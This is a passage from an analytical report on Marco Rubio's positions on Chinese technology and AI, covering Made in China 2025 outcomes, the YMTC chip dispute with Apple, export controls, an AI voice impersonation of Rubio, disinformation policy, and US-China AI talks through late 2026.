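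China also rose from 29th in 2015 to 12th in 2023 in the Global Innovation Index, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Some of the index's indicators reflect a country's size more than its inventiveness, such as the scale of its domestic market, on which China came first. China did badly on "online creativity", which covers software and app development, and the office dismissed this as less relevant to production. That score could be one of the more relevant ones for AI, which is largely software.

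China installed 290,258 industrial robots in 2022, more than the rest of the world combined. This is good evidence that Chinese factories are adopting automation, but Chinese firms supplied only about 35 per cent of their home market that year, and foreign manufacturers supplied the rest. The office also said that China had overtaken the United States in robots per worker. That claim is weaker, because the office put China's manufacturing workforce at about 38 million, while broader counts exceed 100 million. If the comparison uses the smaller number, China's factories are much less automated than it suggests.

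### Why denying technology was no longer enough

The office's main conclusion follows from the industries that China already leads. Export controls and protection against spies can keep China from getting what the United States has, but they do little in shipbuilding or electric vehicles, where China no longer needs American technology. Rubio's office wrote that a defensive strategy was still justified but "cannot be our only response". It recommended that the United States:

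- support industries that are critical to national and economic security, and cut regulation so that companies can build factories
- design trade barriers that also catch Chinese goods sent through other countries or made in Chinese factories abroad
- guard more closely against theft in fields where it still leads, such as aerospace, agriculture and biotechnology.

The conclusion does not say how much this would cost or how the government should choose the industries.

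The office also said it would judge only whether China had reached its goals, not whether it had used the right policies. But China's success is weak support for an American industrial policy if nobody knows which policies worked. Some of the report's own examples count against such a policy. Chinese planners largely failed to foresee commercial drones, now one of the country's great successes. The farm machinery they did subsidize was often shoddy, and some of the subsidy money was stolen.

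Blaugher and colleagues found that China did best where it had long-term state support, integrated supply chains or economies of scale, as in electric vehicles. They also noted that state support had put China on course to dominate shipbuilding before the 2015 plan. China did worse where a few foreign companies held specialized knowledge, as in aircraft and advanced chips. This suggests that subsidies could help some American industries, but that money alone would not be enough in others.

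In 2022 Rubio voted against the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, because he thought it had too few safeguards to keep the resulting technology from China.

### Apple and the Chinese memory chips

Rubio's work on Chinese technology as vice chairman was mostly defensive. The best-documented case began on 31 March 2022, when he wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about reports that Apple might buy YMTC's memory chips for iPhones. Rubio (2022) said that YMTC was a state-owned company with extensive links to the Chinese military, and that its success was integral to Made in China 2025. He feared that a heavily subsidized YMTC would drive American and allied chipmakers out of the market.

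Rubio wanted the Commerce Department to put YMTC on its Entity List immediately. American companies need a licence to export to firms on this list. He also warned Cook that Apple could lose money if it came to depend on a supplier that the government later blacklisted.

In September 2022, Rubio and Michael McCaul, the top Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned Apple in the Financial Times about using Chinese memory chips, according to Silicon UK's *US Lawmakers Warn Apple Over Chinese Memory Chips*. The Irish Times' *US lawmakers warn Apple on using Chinese group's chips in new iPhone* (2022) reported that lawmakers had already asked Apple about YMTC and got no response.

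On 22 September, Rubio, Warner, Schumer and Cornyn asked Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, for a public report on YMTC. Their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rubio Urge DNI to Review Risk Chinese Chipmaker YMTC Presents* (2022), was more carefully worded than Rubio's own. It said that YMTC "appears to have" strong ties to a programme linking civilian industry with the military, and that its parent company "allegedly" supplied the armed forces. The senators had also asked for the Entity List designation in July.

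Apple dropped the plan, a decision Rubio's office later attributed to the political backlash. On 15 December the Commerce Department announced that it was adding YMTC to the Entity List, along with 21 organizations in China's AI chip industry. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), does not mention the senators. They may have influenced the decision, but the department had already introduced broad chip controls in October and was monitoring YMTC through its separate Unverified List.

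The listing did not bar American companies from buying YMTC's chips, because the Entity List restricts what a company can buy from the United States, not what it can sell to Americans. By 2024 YMTC was reportedly making the most advanced memory chip of its kind on the market. Political pressure had worked on Apple in 2022. In July 2026 a group of senators again urged the company to reject chips from YMTC and from CXMT, another Chinese memory maker, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration opposed such purchases, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*, pointed out that no rule prevented them.

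### Huawei, open chip designs and research ties

Rubio also wanted the Commerce Department to revoke licences that let American companies keep selling to Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. The department revoked some of them in May 2024. That September, Rubio's office was still calling for a future administration to deny more licences for SMIC and YMTC and to sanction Chinese suppliers to all three companies.

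In October 2023 Rubio and Warner were among several lawmakers who called for action on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. Anyone can use it without a licence, so it gives Chinese designers an alternative to Western standards. The Commerce Department said in 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but it imposed no specific controls while Rubio was in the Senate. Controls would be hard to enforce because the standard is already public, like an AI model that a company has released for download.

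Rubio had more success on research ties. An example in *The World China Made* helps explain his amendments on foreign visitors to the National Laboratories. During the Obama administration, Oak Ridge National Laboratory signed an agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences that, according to Rubio's office, gave China the plans for a thorium reactor. China approved an experimental reactor of this type in 2023. The ban Congress passed in December 2024 was narrower than the one Rubio had proposed and covered the nuclear weapons laboratories and production plants.

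### Spreading AI through the economy

Rubio also doubted that the United States was investing enough in AI and quantum computing. "I don't know if we're investing enough in those capabilities," he said at an intelligence summit, according to MeriTalk, which gives the day only as Thursday. That was 13 July, since INSA's *2023 Intelligence and National Security Summit* (2023) dates the event to 13 and 14 July, and ClearanceJobs' *It's Not the Booty Dances, It's the Data Bytes and Disinformation* (2023) covered the same panel on 13 July.

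Rubio did not say how much more the country should spend. Warner, on the same panel, said the Defense Department did a "crummy job" of turning new inventions into properly funded programmes. If he was right, more money for research would achieve little unless the military also got better at using the results.

Jeffrey Ding made a similar point about whole economies when he testified to the committee two months later. He argued that a country gains more from spreading an important technology through many industries than from inventing it first, and that China was slow to spread technologies. His argument is a good test of the 2024 report because papers and patents are a poor measure of how many businesses use a technology.

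The report's evidence on this is mixed. Sales of electric cars in China grew from about 75,000 in 2014 to 6 million in 2023, and robots spread quickly through its factories, so China can clearly adopt some technologies fast. But the number of tractors on Chinese farms fell after 2015, and most of the Chinese sites on a World Economic Forum list of advanced factories and supply chains belonged to foreign companies. Ding's argument seems weakest for factory equipment that the state is keen to promote. It may still hold for AI, much of which is software for offices and services.

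By late 2026, China's best AI models were only months behind the best publicly available American ones. The real gap is probably wider, because American companies have stronger models they have not released. It is still much smaller than the gap in chipmaking, partly because Chinese developers have been able to use American chips. Many Chinese models are free to download, which could make it easier for both Chinese and American businesses to adopt AI.

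## From senator to Secretary of State: what carried over, 2025–2026

Rubio took over the State Department on 21 January 2025, and President Trump later made him National Security Advisor as well. A Secretary of State carries out the president's policy, so Rubio's official acts are weaker evidence of his own views than his Senate speeches. Speaking about Iran in June 2026, he told senators, "We take our directives from the President," and added that the president's demands matched his own thinking as a senator.

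### The testimony of June 2026

Rubio made that remark on 2 June at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on his department's budget, transcribed in Rev's *State Department Senate Budget Hearing*. AI came up because Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether export controls on chipmaking equipment were critical to keeping America's technological advantage over China. Rubio agreed and said the controls mattered most for high-end chips.

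He then praised Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals to finished chips. He thought 13 or 14 countries had joined, including the United States. Sweden had become the first European Union member to sign, in March. Rubio also mentioned a 4,000-acre site in the Philippines where the United States and the Philippines plan to work together on AI and other advanced technology.

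The emphasis on allies is the main change from 2023, when Rubio asked how any one country could regulate AI. In 2026 he wanted a coalition that would also lead on "the standards that will govern how AI is used". He gave no example of such a standard. Pax Silica, as he described it, is about who supplies the chips and minerals. Its members could share a supply chain and still regulate AI quite differently.

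Rubio said the United States was a global leader in AI but that its lead was "not irreversible" and would be hard to sustain. He did not repeat his warning that hasty regulation could give China the lead.

At the 2023 hearing, Rubio had wavered over whether mass job displacement was a national security matter. He was now firmer, saying that AI would eliminate some white-collar jobs and that the resulting pressures "could destabilize societies all over the world", as Ramirez Uribe (2026) reported in *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*. Jeffrey Ding had told the 2023 hearing something close to this. Rubio urged the Senate to think about the problem but proposed no policy. He also expected new jobs or skills to replace the lost ones, as happened with industrialization, but did not say what would happen if they came too slowly.

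Ricketts pressed him on a weakness in the equipment controls. Allied governments restrict sales to China less tightly than the United States does, so their companies can fill orders that American companies must refuse. Nine days later, David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who favours tighter controls, told another Senate committee that Japan and the Netherlands were the main gaps (Feith, 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). He credited the administration with important negotiations but said they had not yet produced results.

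Rubio agreed that allies should follow similar standards and hoped Pax Silica would build a consensus. He said the obstacle was that companies in allied countries, like those in America, want to sell to a market as large as China's. Ricketts proposed a stronger remedy, the MATCH Act. *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan bill to keep "chokepoint" equipment from adversaries. If talks with allies failed, the bill would block the foreign sales. Ricketts said he hoped for Rubio's support and then changed the subject, so Rubio neither backed the bill nor opposed it. As a senator, Rubio had readily asked for specific restrictions, but a Secretary who endorses a bill may commit the whole administration.

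### The fake Rubio

In mid-June 2025 somebody used AI to impersonate Rubio. The impostor opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov, and contacted at least five people. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* lists them as three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and invited one by text message to talk on Signal. The State Department thought the impostor was probably trying to get access to information or accounts.

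The department warned all its diplomatic and consular posts in a cable dated 3 July, according to Bloomberg's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). That was more than two weeks after the impostor opened the account, though officials may not have learned of it right away. The Washington Post broke the story on 8 July. Goldman (2025) wrote two days later that there was no public evidence that any recipient had been fooled.

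Rubio responded during a visit to Malaysia. Psaledakis, in *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators*, quotes him as saying that foreign ministers had called the department within days of his taking office to ask whether he had just texted them. He said he generally used official channels for this reason, and that anyone with a recording of a person's voice could make such a fake.

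Rubio had asked Haines in May 2024 who would tell voters that a video was fake, and the incident is only a partial answer. The State Department could speak with authority because the person impersonated was its own head, who knew what he had and hadn't sent. It also issued the warning without knowing who was responsible, as Rubio had said officials should do in the last days of a campaign.

But the department was warning diplomats, who had no partisan reason to doubt it and could check a suspicious message by calling Washington, an option voters don't have. The timing would not have worked in an election either, since the fake video in Rubio's hypothetical came out 72 hours before the vote.

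Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China's Communist Party, had used a deepfake of himself to put a question to witnesses that March. In a letter to Rubio dated 14 July, he asked whether the department had an official procedure for deciding if a message from a foreign leader was authentic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). He also asked what it was doing to stop a deepfake from causing a diplomatic incident or a faulty intelligence judgement. Krishnamoorthi had no information that a foreign state was behind the Rubio messages.

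His questions concern the reverse of the problem Rubio faced in Malaysia. A foreign minister who doubts a message from Rubio can call the State Department, but in a crisis American officials might have to judge whether a recording of a Chinese general is real when Beijing has reasons to lie about it. Rubio's advice to use official channels works only while those channels are open and both sides trust them.

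### Closing the counter-disinformation office

On 16 April 2025 Rubio closed the State Department's Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office. It was the successor to the Global Engagement Center, which tracked propaganda by foreign governments and terrorist groups. Congress had already effectively cut off the center's funding in December 2024, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, and the department had reorganized what was left.

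He gave censorship as his reason. In a post quoted by The Kyiv Independent, he said the office had cost more than $50 million a year and had "actively silenced and censored the voices of Americans". Rubio (2025) made the same case in an op-ed for The Federalist, a conservative website, and promised that the center would not return under any name. The Federalist was an interested party because it and The Daily Wire had sued the State Department in 2023 for funding the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites.

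Conservatives had some grounds for complaint. The center had at times identified American websites and social media accounts that it believed were amplifying misinformation, particularly about the war in Ukraine, according to The Times of Israel's *Accusing it of targeting Americans, Rubio shutters office that tracks disinfo*. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the center "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

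However, criticizing a website is different from silencing it. Security Management's *Trump Administration Shuts Down U.S. Office Tracking and Reporting Foreign Disinformation* noted that Rubio's statement offered no evidence for the charge. Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Murphy, two Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the charge a "baseless conspiracy theory" in a letter to Rubio that September (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2025).

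Other critics were more concerned about what the country had lost. Issue One, a political reform group, said the closure would erode critical protections. David Salvo of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which studies foreign interference, thought it would do lasting damage to national security.

Other agencies made similar cuts. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's foreign influence task force, and CISA suspended staff who had worked on election disinformation. In August Tulsi Gabbard, Haines's successor as Director of National Intelligence, announced that other parts of her office would absorb its Foreign Malign Influence Center.

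The closure of the State Department office is consistent with the distrust Rubio had expressed as a senator. It does not directly contradict his 2024 demand for someone to take charge, because the office dealt mainly with propaganda abroad. The officials who warned American voters in 2024 worked for the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and CISA, none of which Rubio ran.

But the closure did not meet that demand either, because it removed an office that Republicans distrusted without creating a voice that both parties trust. As National Security Advisor, Rubio was also responsible for coordinating the agencies, which left him better placed than he had been in the Senate to decide who should speak.

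### Back to countering propaganda

Within a year Rubio was asking diplomats to take on some of the same work. In a cable reported on 31 March 2026, he told them to expose foreign influence operations and coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations units (Satter, 2026, *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*). He also told embassies to counter hostile messages, widen access to information and find local people to make America's case.

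The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, saw merit in using embassies because their staff can follow what is circulating locally and already know people there (FDD, 2026). It also pointed out that military psychological operations teams have supported embassies for decades, including in Colombia.

Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer who had dealt with the Global Engagement Center, was much more critical in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* (2026). He thought the center had rightly focused on foreign interference and had funded useful work on Chinese campaigns. Now individual embassies would have to take on well-funded operations that had been running for years.

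Rubio's cable recommended Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users attach corrections to posts. This fits his earlier suspicion of professional fact-checkers, because ordinary users write the notes and decide which ones appear. But Uren pointed out that a note needs broad agreement, so an organized group can block one by making opinion look divided. A note also corrects a single post without affecting the network of accounts behind it.

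According to The Guardian's account of the cable, which Uren quotes, embassies were to recruit local influencers and academics so that American-funded messages would feel locally produced. If the embassies concealed the funding, other countries could fairly call this foreign influence. Angus King argued in 2024 that audiences should know who is speaking, and American officials would find it harder to ask Russia for that openness while hiding their own role.

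The cable revives part of the closed office's work but spreads it across many embassies, whereas Rubio had asked in 2024 for one responsible official. He had told reporters in 2025 that the department would spend its money on "pro-American messaging", and that free speech was the best way to counter disinformation. Free speech helps when people have time to argue over a claim, but it is less useful against the fake that worried him most, which would appear too late for anyone to rebut.

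### Student visas and chip sales

On 28 May 2025 Rubio announced that the State Department would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with ties to the Communist Party or in critical fields of study. Like his Senate amendments on foreign visitors to the National Laboratories, the policy aimed to limit technology transfer through research, but it could reach students at any university. President Trump soon softened it, saying in June that Chinese students would still be welcome as part of a trade deal and speaking in August of admitting 600,000. Rubio's announcement is therefore not a reliable indication of how the government treated most Chinese students.

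Chip sales are harder to reconcile with his Senate record. As Feith recounts, in April 2025 the administration blocked exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for that market. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it also approved sales of the stronger H200. Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, remained barred.

The Commerce Department then set fairly strict licensing rules, and China had received no H200s by April 2026. Feith thought Beijing might be as responsible for this as Washington, because some Chinese officials may want their companies to buy from Huawei. The approval still mattered because, in his judgement, the H200 was far better than anything China could make in quantity. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

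As a senator, Rubio pressed for more Entity List designations and fewer export licences. Feith reported that Entity List additions in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. The administration had also shelved a rule extending the list to companies at least half owned by a listed one, after Beijing threatened to retaliate. The Commerce Department, not the State Department, makes these decisions, so they don't show that Rubio changed his mind.

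Two senators raised the chip sales at the June hearing. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, included them in a long list of complaints. Rubio said he disagreed with most of them but had no time to go through them, and answered only a question about Cuba. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then asked what Rubio would say to China experts who saw the H200 sales and thought Beijing had gained more than Washington from Trump's recent visit. Rubio talked about aircraft sales, farm goods and the value of direct contact between the two countries, but not about chips. Schatz asked again why the United States would sell China its "second best chips", but moved on before Rubio could reply.

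Rubio's silence could mean that he disagreed with the sales or that he preferred not to discuss another department's decision. He described a period of "strategic stability" with China, and said that the United States could not rely on one country for 90 per cent of anything critical, such as certain minerals. His answers suggest that the administration is cautious because China can retaliate against tighter controls while that dependence lasts. That reasoning is consistent with what his Senate office wrote in 2024 about industrial weakness, but it leads to a more cautious policy than he advocated then.

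Feith disputed that controls mainly push China to become self-sufficient. He pointed out that China had come to dominate industries such as high-speed rail, electric vehicles and shipbuilding without facing comparable American controls. Those are three of the four industries in which Rubio's office had found China leading the world.

### Copied models

The State Department took a harder line on Chinese companies that copy American AI models. On 24 April 2026 it sent a cable telling diplomats around the world to raise the problem with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The concern was distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger, more expensive one. Many developers distill their own models, but the department objected to foreign companies distilling American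 ones without permission.

The cable named DeepSeek, and Satter reported that it also mentioned two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Its stated purpose was to warn about the risks of using distilled models and to prepare for possible further action. GDN Online's *State Department orders warning over AI IP theft* reported that the department had also sent a separate message for diplomats to raise with Beijing. DeepSeek had previously said it trained its V3 model on data collected from the web and had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models.

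This continues Rubio's long campaign against technology transfer, although a departmental cable does not prove that he was personally involved. The problem has also changed. The measures he favoured as a senator applied to equipment, company deals and visiting scientists, but a company that distils a model needs only the model's answers, which it can collect from abroad through ordinary-looking accounts. Diplomats can make foreign buyers wary of the resulting models, but they cannot stop the copying. In June Feith complained that the administration had publicized the problem without acting to counter it.

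### AI talks with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a more prominent voice than Rubio on AI talks with China in late 2026. American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September alongside economic and trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) from Xinhua, a Chinese state media outlet. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

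On 10 November, a week before the two leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods and create the alert channel.

Rubio was more guarded the same day. When reporters at a G7 meeting asked him whether there had been serious talks with China on AI guardrails, he said there had been conversations at a technical level, but "that's still a work in progress" and there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). He thought the subject should come up at the summit. The two men did not necessarily disagree, because an alert channel is a much smaller commitment than a shared limit on what either country may build.

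Rubio also spoke by phone with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, before the summit. The Straits Times reported in *China's foreign minister says call with US' Rubio was 'positive and constructive'* (2026) that Beijing called the conversation positive and constructive. Rubio therefore took part in the preparations, but Bessent had the larger role on AI, according to published accounts.

An alert channel resembles the back-channel talks that Benjamin Jensen recommended in 2023 in response to Rubio's fear that AI could mislead a dictator. Rubio now makes a similar case for talking to China in general. He said at the June hearing that the two governments needed to communicate, if only to calm disputes that could escalate. A channel for reporting accidents would help less if a leader had decided on war and saw no accident to report.

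After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this second agreement.

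In 2023, Rubio worried about limits that bound only American forces. A promise by both countries would ease that worry only if each could tell whether the other was keeping it, and the leaders announced no way of checking.
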